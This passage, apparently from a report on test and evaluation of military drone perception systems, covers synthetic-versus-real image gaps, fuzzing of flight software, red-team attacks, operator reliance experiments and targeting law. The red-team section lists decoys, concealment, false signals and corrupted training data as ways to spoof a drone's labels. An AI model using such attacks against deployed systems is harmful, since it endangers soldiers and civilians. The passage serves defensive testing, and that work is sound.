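A detector may do better or worse on simulated pictures than on photographs. The survey *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) gives as reasons differences in the objects' appearance, the weather, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. Recent results suggest that even the direction of the gap varies, which would mean that testers can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

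*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares real and synthetic drone pictures in two cases. In the first, four vision-language systems had to find debris that an image generator had added to real views of roads. All four had F1 scores 0.08 to 0.21 lower on the 200 synthetic pictures than on 76 real ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on both sets, so a buyer would have chosen it using either one.

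In the second case, four detectors of people and vehicles all scored higher on synthetic pictures than on real ones. Faster R-CNN had the highest average precision on the real pictures, at 20 out of 100, but the lowest on the synthetic ones, at 26. RF-DETR scored 19 on the real pictures and came first on the synthetic ones, at 39. A buyer who chose RF-DETR from the synthetic results would have given up only about a point of average precision on real pictures, but expecting it to score 39 on them would have been a much worse mistake.

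The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the two sets also showed different scenes. The real pictures came from VisDrone, while the synthetic ones showed scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and water rescues. But when Zhi and colleagues compared the synthetic pictures with real ones of the same kinds of scene, they found that the synthetic sets had far too few small objects. In the scenes of illegal parking, 81 per cent of the real pictures had labelled pedestrians and none of the synthetic ones did. A drone that passed a test on such pictures could still be very bad at telling a driver from a passer-by.

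Synthetic pictures seem more useful for finding where a detector is weak than for measuring how weak it is. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 pictures with 304 combinations of scene, season and weather to test three types of vehicle detector, each trained on three sets of real aerial pictures. The detectors tended to do badly on the same kinds of scene in synthetic and real pictures, often urban and industrial areas. Adding a few thousand real pictures of the difficult scenes to the training data improved average precision by up to 13 per cent.

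This is encouraging for test planners, because cheap pictures can show where to send the expensive drones. However, the pictures showed the scene from directly overhead, at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. At that scale a car is about 36 pixels long, but a person's shoulders span only about four. The results therefore apply to vehicles and don't support claims about people, let alone about what they are carrying.

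People are harder to simulate. In *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on synthetic pictures of people and tested them on four sets of real drone pictures. Average precision under a lenient overlap rule ranged from 19 to 65 out of 100 across the four sets, so a score in one real setting is a poor guide to the score in another. The main comparison doesn't include a detector trained entirely on real pictures, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the simulation.

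Li and colleagues also tried to make the synthetic pictures more realistic by adjusting the colours and lighting of the whole picture. This brought the pictures closer to real ones on a standard measure of similarity, but precision on the easiest set fell from 65 to 30 because the process damaged the tiny human figures. Repairing the figures and removing badly drawn ones raised precision to 68. Testers should therefore compare the simulated people with real ones at the size the drone sees them, since looking convincing on a large screen is poor evidence.

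### From simulated flights to real ones

The gap also affects how the drone flies. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes tests of Drone Response, software that flies search-and-rescue drones. The researchers used fuzzing, in which a program automatically tries huge numbers of combinations of commands, delays and disturbances. They concentrated on changes in what the drone is doing, such as when a person takes over during take-off. The fallbacks in an assurance case depend on these changes.

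Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed. The researchers grouped the failures into 11 kinds and reviewed them with the system's chief architect. Seven were faults in how the drone switched between modes, one was a fault in the autopilot, and three were false alarms caused by missing logic in the test software.

They then tried to reproduce six of the seven mode faults with a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and flying on, and a pilot had to take over to save it. The other two faults involved geofences, the software boundaries that keep a drone in or out of an area. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's poor model of geofences. The real drone also often reacted to these boundaries earlier than expected.

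This result is awkward because keep-out zones seemed the easiest part of the assurance case to prove. The logic may be sound while the simulated boundary behaves differently from the real one. The experiment also flew only the simulated failures, so it could not show whether some simulated successes would fail in the air, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A test plan should include flights of both.

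The software's own developers had meanwhile found one of the seven mode faults in 18 months of testing, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. Ordinary flying repeats common situations, so it can continue for a long time without producing the rare combination that causes a crash.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the drone's real computer to a simulated world. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends it as a step between virtual and physical tests. These tests can show whether the software runs fast enough on the drone's own processor, but they cannot correct inaccuracies in the simulated street.

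### What a red team checks

A red team looks for weaknesses in the system before an opponent can exploit them. If a drone mislabels one person in 1,000, the people it mislabels may have something in common, and an opponent who discovers what they share can cause the error on purpose. Even thousands of random trials reveal little about this risk, because an opponent does not choose situations at random.

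| What the red team changes | What may go wrong | What testers should record |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, such as the mix of vehicles or how people move | The labels depended on habits of the training scenes | Errors for each affiliation, before and after |
| Decoys | Objects that are no threat appear as hostile | Wrong hostile labels in each district |
| Concealment | Hostile entities disappear from the COP | Hostile entities missed, and whether the COP calls the area safe |
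| False signals | The drone misjudges its own position or accepts a false friend | Time before the system notices; keep-out zones entered |
| Corrupted data | A training set, map or update contains planted errors | Whether the developer's checks find them before a flight |

Decoys and concealment can have large effects even when the detector itself has not become worse. With a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, 80 per cent of the hostile labels in the example district are right. Ten decoys that the system labels hostile would reduce that to 56 per cent. Concealment that cut the detection rate to 60 per cent would leave eight of the 20 hostile entities unmarked instead of one. Because 71 per cent of the hostile labels on the COP would still be right, an operator who judged the system by checking those labels might not notice the missed entities.

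DARPA assigned the red team to try to spoof ANSR's software across the full range of conditions in which soldiers would use it. The programme's 5 per cent limit on lost performance applies to these tests. DARPA also planned simulated experiments in multiplayer games, whose human players, unlike scripted pedestrians, can presumably adapt to the drone's behaviour.

A red team chooses its attempts, so success in 30 of 100 does not mean that the system has a 30 per cent failure rate. If every attempt fails, the system may be robust or the team may be weak. The test report should therefore state how much the team knew about the software, how long it had and what it tried. An opponent may learn a good deal from a captured drone, so a team that has seen only sales material is a poor substitute for that opponent.

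### What GARD and SABER have found

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme (GARD) studied defences for machine-learning software. DARPA's programme page says that existing defences tend to work only against particular attacks, and that common measures of robustness may have little to do with security. To address this, GARD produced Armory, a public testbed in which researchers can alter a scenario and, according to DARPA (2021), check whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks. Developers who have hardened a detector against one red team's attacks should therefore test it against new ones.

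DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA's Matt Turek told the outlet that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and attacks that someone could carry out physically. This assessment comes from the programme's sponsor and gives no indication of how much accuracy a defended system keeps on a battlefield.

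DARPA started its next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), from the position that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". It writes that researchers have usually tested attacks in settings with far more control than a battlefield would allow. The danger could be smaller on a battlefield than in the laboratory, because an attack that works on a clean picture may fail against a moving camera in poor light. It could also be larger if an adversary combined several weaknesses. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the agency had not fully explored how an adversary might do this.

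DARPA announced SABER on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). Its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers autonomous ground and air systems. In a briefing, DARPA (2025) proposed to test whether a red team with the new tools assesses battlefield systems better than a team without them. The comparison is a good idea because when a red team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret unless somebody has measured how good the team is.

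AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the SABER programme would last about two years, with three-quarters of that time for building the team and its tools and making assessments. As of October 2026, no measurement of lost accuracy from SABER appears to be public. A buyer therefore has no public figure for how much less accurate a defended drone's labels become against a capable opponent in a city, and would have to pay for that test.

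### Live trials in a training town

Live trials include things that a simulator's designers may have left out, such as dirt on the lens, interference from other radios and people who behave oddly. ANSR's live exercises could be held at a site like Muscatatuck in Indiana, a former state institution that the National Guard runs as a training town, with streets, tunnels and many buildings.

Even 3,000 successful flights in one training town would provide limited evidence about other places. With a correlation of 0.1 between flight results, they would be equivalent to about ten independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. Ten flights in each of several towns would provide more evidence about a new city than hundreds in one. A single range may be most useful for checking the simulator. Testers can model the town in the simulator, predict the result of each flight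 and see how often the predictions are right.

The town also has no ordinary residents, so testers need actors. To rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the system must label 598 non-hostile people without an error. A hundred actors who each appear in six runs provide 600 appearances, but not 600 independent people. The actors should also swap roles and clothes between runs. Otherwise, the software may learn which jackets the "fighters" wear or recognise actors from earlier runs, and testers may mistake this for an ability to identify fighters.

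Scoring is easier in some other military trials. The US Air Force flew F-16s modified for autonomy at Eglin Air Force Base in June 2026, and DARPA plans to use them to test several AI agents in live flight. Everyone in such an exercise can know in advance which aircraft is on which side. In a town, testers have to put a position tracker on every actor and record each one's role, and they still have to account for people who wander into view.

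### Testing again after a change

Developers usually change software before a test programme is complete. Drone Response's developers made 889 recorded changes in the 18 months that researchers studied, or about 50 a month. Testers cannot repeat 3,000 missions in 300 or more districts for each change.

Testers can rerun the simulated tests. The fuzzing tests took 248 hours on one computer, and several computers could finish them over a weekend. Regression testing means repeating old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that worked before. Such damage may not show in the totals. If the old version labels 980 of 1,000 people correctly and the new one 982, the new version may have corrected 12 errors and introduced ten. Testers should look at those ten, particularly if all of them are friends labelled hostile.

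A fixed set of scenarios gradually becomes less useful as a test, because developers see the results and adjust the software until it passes. Testers need some scenarios that the developers never see, and need to replace them from time to time. They should also fly some new tests when a detector, camera or map changes, since the change may alter the gap between simulation and reality measured in earlier flights.

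### Rules and people

The 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and for regression tests after software changes. In December 2024, the department's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests put equipment in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, whereas developmental tests mainly help the builders.

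In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that applies the manual to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors for support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and the Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year. Critics in Congress said the cut would weaken independent oversight. The armed services' own test organisations still carry out most trials, but the office was the part of the system that could report to Congress without answering to the service that wanted the weapon.

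The effect on a small drone could be less than one would expect from the numbers, because the law requires independent operational testing mainly for large programmes. A cheap drone may never have come under the office's supervision. In that case, its buyers also decide how much testing is enough. They may need outside help to judge a red-team report, and Bastian said that no well-developed capability yet existed to assess fielded battlefield AI for vulnerabilities.

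### Field first or test first

Supporters of fast fielding argue that the conditions of a war change before a long test programme ends. In Ukraine, both sides alter their drones and jammers within weeks, so a system that spends two years in testing may arrive with defences against obsolete threats. Soldiers also find problems that no test designer imagined. Delay can also leave soldiers killed or injured, if a patrol walks into an ambush that an imperfect drone would have revealed.

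These are good arguments for getting prototypes to users early, but weaker ones for relying on users to find the errors. In the example district, soldiers might check the 68 people and vehicles that the system marks as hostile at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They have no reason to check the other 932, so they would learn about the false alarms but not about the fighter the system missed. If an attack kills someone the drone wrongly labelled hostile, the unit may record the attack as a success.

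The Drone Response developers' experience also suggests that flying a system many times may not reveal its faults. They flew their working system regularly and had good reason to make it safe, but they missed six of the seven faults that a systematic search found in ten days of computing.

A few weeks of independent testing at one training town will not establish an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so a rule that nobody may use the drone until testers have shown such a rate would amount to a ban. A ban may be right where the drone's labels support an attack. Where a label only prompts a second look, a false alarm wastes only 30 seconds, so a much looser limit would do, and a few hundred well-chosen trials could show that the drone meets it.

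A unit could therefore start by using the drone for searches, after an independent team has tested its collision avoidance, keep-out zones and fallbacks. Each new district would then add evidence that no single test range can supply, provided that someone other than the developer checks the drone's labels against the facts for a random sample of the people it labelled, including those it marked as neutral.

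## Measuring how far operators rely on the system

A field trial may show that only 28 per cent of a system's hostile labels are right. The people who review the labels partly determine whether the wrong ones send a patrol down another street or lead to an attack. A careful reviewer may remove most of the errors, while a tired one may approve everything on the screen. Someone who has seen the system make a silly mistake may ignore it even when it is right. Tests of the drone alone can't predict how reviewers will respond, so testers have to measure the operators as well.

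### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means acting on a system's output more readily than its reliability justifies, and underreliance means acting on it less readily than that. Psychologists often call these misuse and disuse. Operators should be less prone to both if their trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

An operator who relies too much on the system may make a commission error, accepting a wrong label even though he can see that the "rifle" is a pipe. He may also make an omission error, failing to act because the system gave no warning. In the example district, an omission error could leave the one fighter whom the system did not mark as hostile unchecked.

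Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two motives for overreliance. People avoid mental effort when they can, and checking the system's label takes some. They may also want to share the blame with the machine and with whoever decided to use it, which the researchers call moral buffering. Better information may help with the first motive, but an operator who wants to share the blame has a reason to accept a label even when he doubts it.

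Underreliance also occurs with good equipment. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) mentions US Army operators who refuse to use the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing. They land it by hand instead, with a long checklist that gives them more chances to make a mistake. Raising trust would help those operators, but it would worsen the decisions of a reviewer who already approves too many labels. Simply increasing soldiers' trust is therefore the wrong aim for a programme.

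### Ability and readiness

Suppose two operators each look at pictures of 100 hostile people and 100 others. The first calls 84 of the hostile people and 16 of the others hostile. The second is more cautious and calls only 50 of the hostile people and two of the others hostile. He misses many more hostile people, but he may be just as good at telling the two groups apart and want stronger evidence before he says "hostile".

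Signal detection theory separates the two abilities that such scores mix together. It assumes that each person looks more or less hostile to the operator, who says "hostile" when the impression is strong enough. The impressions made by hostile people and by others form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, d′, measures how well the operator can discriminate. The position of his threshold, c, measures how much evidence he wants:

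d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is another name for the detection rate, and both rates here describe the operator's answers, not the system's labels. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1, 16 per cent becomes −1 and 2 per cent becomes about −2. Both operators have a d′ of about 2, but c is 0 for the first and about 1 for the cautious one. A negative c would mean an operator was quick to say "hostile".

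Better pictures should raise a reviewer's ability to tell hostile contacts from others (d′), while a warning may only shift how readily he calls a contact hostile (c). In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the briefing warned of a threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They were not significantly better at finding real ones, and their false alarms showed a slight, marginally significant rise. A red symbol on the common operating picture (COP) could similarly affect a reviewer before he has looked at the image.

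The best threshold depends on how many of the people shown are hostile and on the cost of each error:

Best threshold = (non-hostile people ÷ hostile people) × (cost of a wrong hostile label ÷ cost of a missed one)

This threshold is a likelihood ratio, like the ones used earlier for cues. On the same scale, the operator's actual threshold is *e* raised to the power c × d′. The Toronto researchers whose work Bryant summarises compared actual and best thresholds to determine whether people relied too much or too little on an identification aid.

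In the example district, 19 of the 68 people and vehicles marked hostile are hostile. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold for judging them hostile is 49 ÷ 19, or 2.6. For the 932 that the system did not mark, it is 931. An operator should therefore accept much weaker evidence against someone the system has marked than against someone it has not. He relies too much on the system only if his threshold for marked people falls below 2.6.

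### What a review can add

Suppose reviewers look at a picture of each of the 68 and either keep or reject the hostile label. The next table compares three invented reviewers.

| Review | Right labels kept, of 19 | Wrong labels kept, of 49 | Share of remaining labels that are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 49 | 28% | – | – |
| Keeps 95% of right labels, rejects a third of wrong ones | 18 | 33 | 36% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
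| Keeps 95% of right labels, rejects 80% of wrong ones | 18 | 10 | 65% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Keeps 80% of right labels, rejects 95% of wrong ones | 15 | 2 | 86% | 2.5 | +0.4 |

The reviewers who reach 65 and 86 per cent are equally good at telling fighters from civilians and differ only in how much evidence they require. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best threshold is 2.6. The lenient reviewer's is 0.37, so by that standard he over-relies on the system. His threshold would be right if missing a hostile person were seven times as serious as labelling a civilian hostile. That may be true when a patrol is choosing a route, but it would be a dangerous assumption when a commander is choosing a target. The strict reviewer's threshold of 2.7 is close to the best one, but he removes four real threats from the COP.

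None of these reviewers makes the labels good enough for an attack. For 99 per cent of the accepted labels to be right, a reviewer who keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones could let through only about one wrong label in 270. Improving the detector first would be more realistic. If its false-alarm rate fell to 0.5 per cent, the lenient reviewer would raise the share of right labels from 80 to 95 per cent. But only one label in five would be wrong before his review, so he might stop checking as carefully. If he rejected only a third of the wrong labels, the share of right labels would be 85 per cent.

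The reviewer also needs information that the system did not use or used badly. If he can only guess from a blurred crop, he rejects right and wrong labels at the same rate and the share stays at 28 per cent. Even with a clear picture, he may misidentify the builder with the drill, as the network did. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of randomly chosen wrong labels may therefore reject far fewer of the system's actual errors.

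### Experiments with imperfect aids

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) asked 91 college students to look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Some students worked alone and others had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse (relying on the aid too much) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little), at 27 per cent compared with 13 per cent, whatever the aid's reliability.

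These rates don't necessarily mean that misuse caused more mistakes. The 27 per cent may be the share of the aid's wrong answers that students followed, and the 13 per cent the share of its right answers that they rejected. If so, on 200 slides with an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, students would make about five mistakes by following its 20 wrong answers and 23 by rejecting its 180 right ones. At 60 per cent reliability, the figures would be about 22 and 16. A buyer therefore needs both the rates and the counts. The students also only had to find soldiers, not decide which side they were on.

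Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an aid that helps soldiers identify friendly troops. A soldier points a rifle-mounted device at someone, and it sends a laser query to which a friendly soldier's helmet responds. If there is no response, the person may be hostile, neutral or a friend with a broken device. According to Bryant, participants who thought the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But their beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to how much they relied on it, and they found its reliability hard to estimate. When the researchers told them how reliable it was, they came to trust and rely on it appropriately.

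Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. In Bryant's summary, participants discriminated better when a graphical symbol degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the identification and its reliability than when it showed them separately. This makes sense, because a busy operator may never look at a separate reliability display.

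These results support telling operators how reliable a system is, but the figure has to measure how often the kind of label they are judging is right. In the example district, "95 per cent accurate" correctly describes the system's average accuracy and its detection rate, but only 28 per cent of its hostile labels are right. Disclosing the 95 per cent figure would therefore cause over-reliance if reviewers used it to judge hostile labels. The experimenters also knew the aid's exact reliability because they had set it, whereas nobody knows a system's exact reliability in a new district.

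In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) tested soldiers under more realistic conditions. Twelve US military police fired live rounds at friendly and threat targets, under time pressure, with an identification aid on their rifles. The aid was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable, and goggles reduced the soldiers' vision by different amounts. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot.

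The effect of reliability also depended on vision. This interaction fits the idea that people rely more on an aid when they see poorly, though it doesn't prove it by itself. Kogler found no significant effect on missed threats, but a test with only 12 soldiers could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. The aid caused no practical increase in reaction time, which weakens the objection that soldiers have no time for such a device.

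People may also be unaware that an aid is making them worse at a task. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, found that how reliable automation must be to help people find and identify vehicles depends on the range of the targets, the type of error the aid makes and whether the observer has to find a vehicle or say what type it is. An earlier estimate had set a fixed threshold of 70 per cent, below which automation does harm. The factors Monfort identified strongly affected performance but had less effect on people's ratings of trust and workload. Operators' questionnaire ratings could therefore stay favourable while their identifications were getting worse.

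### Following random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were controlling armed drones. Each participant completed 12 trials:

1. Eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, with a mark for "enemy" or "ally" on every one.
2. One of the pictures returned without its mark. The participant said which mark it had carried and how confident he was.
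3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It did each half the time, at random, but the participant did not know this.
4. The participant decided again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment used 135 students and the second 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67 per cent. In those trials, the students' accuracy fell from an initial 72 per cent to 54 per cent, and the online participants' from 65 to 41 per cent.

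The fall applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, accuracy probably fell by about nine percentage points among the students and about 12 among the online participants. These are still large drops to result from advice that contains no information, especially since the robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes.

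The participants may have had a sensible reason to change their answers. If someone is 55 per cent sure he remembers the mark correctly and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, he should change his answer when it disagrees, because Bayes' theorem then gives him only a 23 per cent chance of being right. If he had been 90 per cent sure, he would still have a 69 per cent chance and should keep his answer. The mistake is believing that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. Online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves, and nobody learned after a trial who had been right.

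Holbrook and colleagues found that students who kept their answer against the robot's advice had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Making the robot look or behave more like a person had only small effects. Online participants changed their answer in 65 per cent of disagreements even when a plain machine showed its advice in a text box, so removing a friendly voice from a drone's display would probably not solve the problem of over-reliance.

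Participants were somewhat less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". If soldiers share this reluctance, it would protect some civilians from being wrongly labelled hostile, but not those the reviewer had already taken for fighters.

### Ignoring labels

In Australian experiments from 2024, labels made no significant difference to decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed military cadets 12 short clips in which someone approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The label was right in some clips, wrong in others and absent in the rest. The first 54 cadets watched clear video. The researchers suspected that this had made the task too easy, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets, but the labels still had no significant effect.

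The cadets made the right decision in 78 per cent of the clear clips and 69 per cent of the blurred ones. The researchers conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, because in the clear clips decisions were right 96 per cent of the time for holding fire and 69 per cent for shooting. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own statistical model. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he has a rifle but 32 per cent if he has an oddly shaped camera.

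The numbers are consistent if 96 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 69 per cent of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, if half the clips contained weapons, the cadets shot about 98 per cent of the armed people and 44 per cent of the unarmed ones. With blurred video, the figures become 93 and 55 per cent. Blurring reduced d′, the signal detection measure of how well the cadets told weapons from harmless objects, from 2.1 to 1.3. It barely changed c, which measures how ready they were to shoot and went from −0.9 to −0.8. On this reading, they were too quick to shoot rather than too slow.

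### Whether uncertainty explains the difference

The obvious explanation is that Holbrook's students were less sure of their answers than the cadets were. Judging by accuracy, the two tasks were about equally hard. Holbrook's students were right in 72 per cent of cases before the robot spoke, and the cadets were right in 69 per cent with blurred video. But Holbrook's students rated their confidence at an average of 55 out of 100, while the cadets overwhelmingly believed that they had decided correctly, even when they had not. The cadets were also more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one.

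Felt uncertainty is therefore a better explanation than difficulty, but the experiments differed in other ways that may matter as much:

- The cadets could see some of the errors for themselves, and many said that they stopped trusting the labels after the first one. Holbrook's participants had no way of finding out that the robot was guessing.
- The cadets watched each clip for about 20 seconds, and some found the pace too slow. Holbrook's participants had less than a second for each picture and then had to rely on memory.
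- The robot answered the exact question that the participant had to decide, and then asked for a new decision. The cadets saw a label on the screen that they could ignore.

The Australian experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 27 cadets together made about 108 decisions with each kind of label. Even if all the decisions were independent, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. An effect of 18 points, the size found among Holbrook's students, would probably have shown up. The cadets themselves said in 45 per cent of answers about blurred video that a wrong label had affected their decision negatively, compared with 34 per cent for clear video.

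A fairer comparison would use the same pictures for everyone and separately vary how clearly people can see them and whether they learn afterwards that the advice was wrong. Until someone runs that comparison, a buyer should expect both results. A drone operator who gets a small cropped image over a poor link and never learns whether the advice was right is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. The same operator may behave like the cadets after one embarrassing and visible mistake.

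### How far the participants resemble soldiers

Much of the evidence comes from students, who differ from soldiers in training, responsibility and what happens to them after a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedure. The Australian cadets were future officers, but only four of the 81 had combat experience and only ten had operated a remote weapon. Their results may apply better to confident young people with video-game experience than to a drone crew in its sixth month of a war.

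Wilson's experiment used participants much closer to the real users, 22 trained US Army drone operators with an average of six years' experience. Each flew an hour-long simulated mission over a busy civilian area, looking for one important target, while a new system reported armoured vehicles. Its alerts were 90 per cent accurate for half the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the others. The groups showed no difference on two standard trust questionnaires. But operators who received the more accurate alerts agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves.

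The difference was largest among the most tired operators, most of whom had started the experiment after a working day of more than 12 hours. They trusted the accurate system more than other operators did, and the inaccurate one less. This contradicts the common assumption that tired people accept a machine's output without question. However, dividing the 22 operators by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. Wilson and colleagues had planned to recruit 34, but the pandemic prevented this. They recorded how operators used the alerts, but their published results cover only the operators' answers to questions, which may not match their behaviour.

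*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes newer research with more soldiers, done for a Pentagon centre that studies calibrated trust. The researchers collected data from 114 US soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They fitted some soldiers with cameras and microphones and followed them through weeks of training and mock battles. This could reveal behaviour that a questionnaire would miss, such as an operator praising a drone and then sending a soldier to check what it reported.

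The overview gives no results on reliance, and the team was still analysing its data. When the researchers statistically analysed the answers to their own questionnaire, they found four factors, including whether the device followed the mission plan and whether it seemed dangerous. One of the four made little sense as an aspect of trust, and they conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". Some of the equipment also failed, and one live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Soldiers may well distrust a drone that keeps breaking, but that is little evidence of whether they would believe its labels.

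Reliance is hard to measure during field exercises because the organisers have other aims. Researchers on Bryant's project planned a field test of how soldiers identify targets, but abandoned it because changing an exercise enough to compare conditions would have disrupted the training. At one exercise in Florida, the forward air controllers whose decisions mattered most were helping to run the event, so they produced no data. A buyer who wants to know how soldiers will use a drone's labels probably has to pay for a separate trial.

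### A procedure for measuring and improving reliance

The trial should use the people, display and radio link that the unit will use in the field. It can run on recorded missions, so that nobody acts on a false label.

1. **Measure reviewers without the system.** They first judge a set of pictures without labels, and then a similar set with labels. Testers calculate d′ and c for both. If d′ does not rise, the labels have not helped the reviewers discriminate, however much they like them. If d′ with labels is no better than that of the system alone, the review adds little.

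2. **Seed known errors.** Testers insert wrong hostile labels and also remove some right ones, because reviewers who only check hostile symbols will never find a missed fighter. The errors should resemble those that the detector really makes, such as builders with drills. The mix matters too. If 95 per cent of the hostile labels in training are right, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time and will learn to go on doing so. In the example district, the same habit would leave 49 wrong labels on the COP.

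3. **Apply realistic time pressure.** Reviewing 68 labels in ten minutes leaves less than nine seconds for each. Testers should measure at that pace and again with more time, with reviewers who are rested and after a full working day. If the share of wrong labels they reject drops from 80 per cent to a third, the unit needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms.

4. **Report the uncertainty of the result.** Suppose ten reviewers each see 20 seeded false labels and reject 80 per cent overall. If each reviewer's results have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 labels are worth only about 69 independent ones. The true rejection rate could then be anywhere from about 71 to 89 per cent, and between 56 and 77 per cent of the remaining hostile labels in the district would be right. More reviewers would narrow this range faster than more labels for each.

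5. **Show uncertainty and source with each label.** The symbol itself should show how likely the label is to be right at the district's base rate, since an operator may overlook a separate gauge. He should also be able to see the cue, its age and the picture behind it, and whether a second report comes from a separate sighting. Testers should then repeat the seeded trial, because a display that operators prefer may not improve their decisions.

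6. **Ask for a judgement before showing the label, but don't depend on it.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance in planning healthy meals. Yet their own participants had already committed themselves to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. More time to think probably helps only if there is something more to look at. Recording the first judgement is useful in any case, because it shows how often operators give way.

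7. **Train on failures as well as successes.** Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend training soldiers with scenarios that show the limits of such software. A course that consisted only of mistakes could teach them to ignore it, as many cadets did after seeing one. Trainees should therefore see a realistic mix, commit themselves to a decision and then learn the truth about every person, including those the system did not mark. In war they may never get that feedback, so training may be their only chance to learn when the labels deserve belief.

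8. **Repeat the trial when the system changes.** Operators who have learned that an old detector confuses drills with rifles may go on rejecting those labels after an update has fixed the fault. They may also miss a new fault because they have never had reason to look for it. The seeded errors therefore have to change with the software.

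## Deciding whether the system may be used

Even with a sound assurance case, honest test reports and a test of the people who will review the labels, an approver has to decide what soldiers may do when the common operational picture (COP) marks someone as hostile. Taking a second look at a man and firing at him are legally different acts, so she may permit the first and forbid the second.

### The law that bears on a label

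The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The UK, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The US signed but never ratified it, though it accepts the core rules on targeting as customary law.

| Article | Rule | Consequence for a label |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A state must determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Lawyers need to know how the system performs in each set of conditions |
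| 48 | Parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | The system's categories have to match these, or someone has to translate |
| 50 | In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, that person counts as one | "Unknown" gives nobody a reason to attack |
| 51 | Attackers may not target civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", or cause excessive civilian harm | A label can be right at noon and wrong at one o'clock |
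| 52 | In case of doubt, a normally civilian object, such as a house, counts as civilian | A house that fighters used yesterday may be a home today |
| 57 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off the attack if it turns out not to be military | Somebody or something has to keep checking until the weapon strikes |

The Protocol has no "hostile" category. A civilian could meet the US symbology standard's definition of a threat without having done anything to lose his protection, so even an accurate hostile label doesn't settle whether it is lawful to attack him. A fighter who has surrendered may still be labeled hostile on the COP, but shooting him would be a crime.

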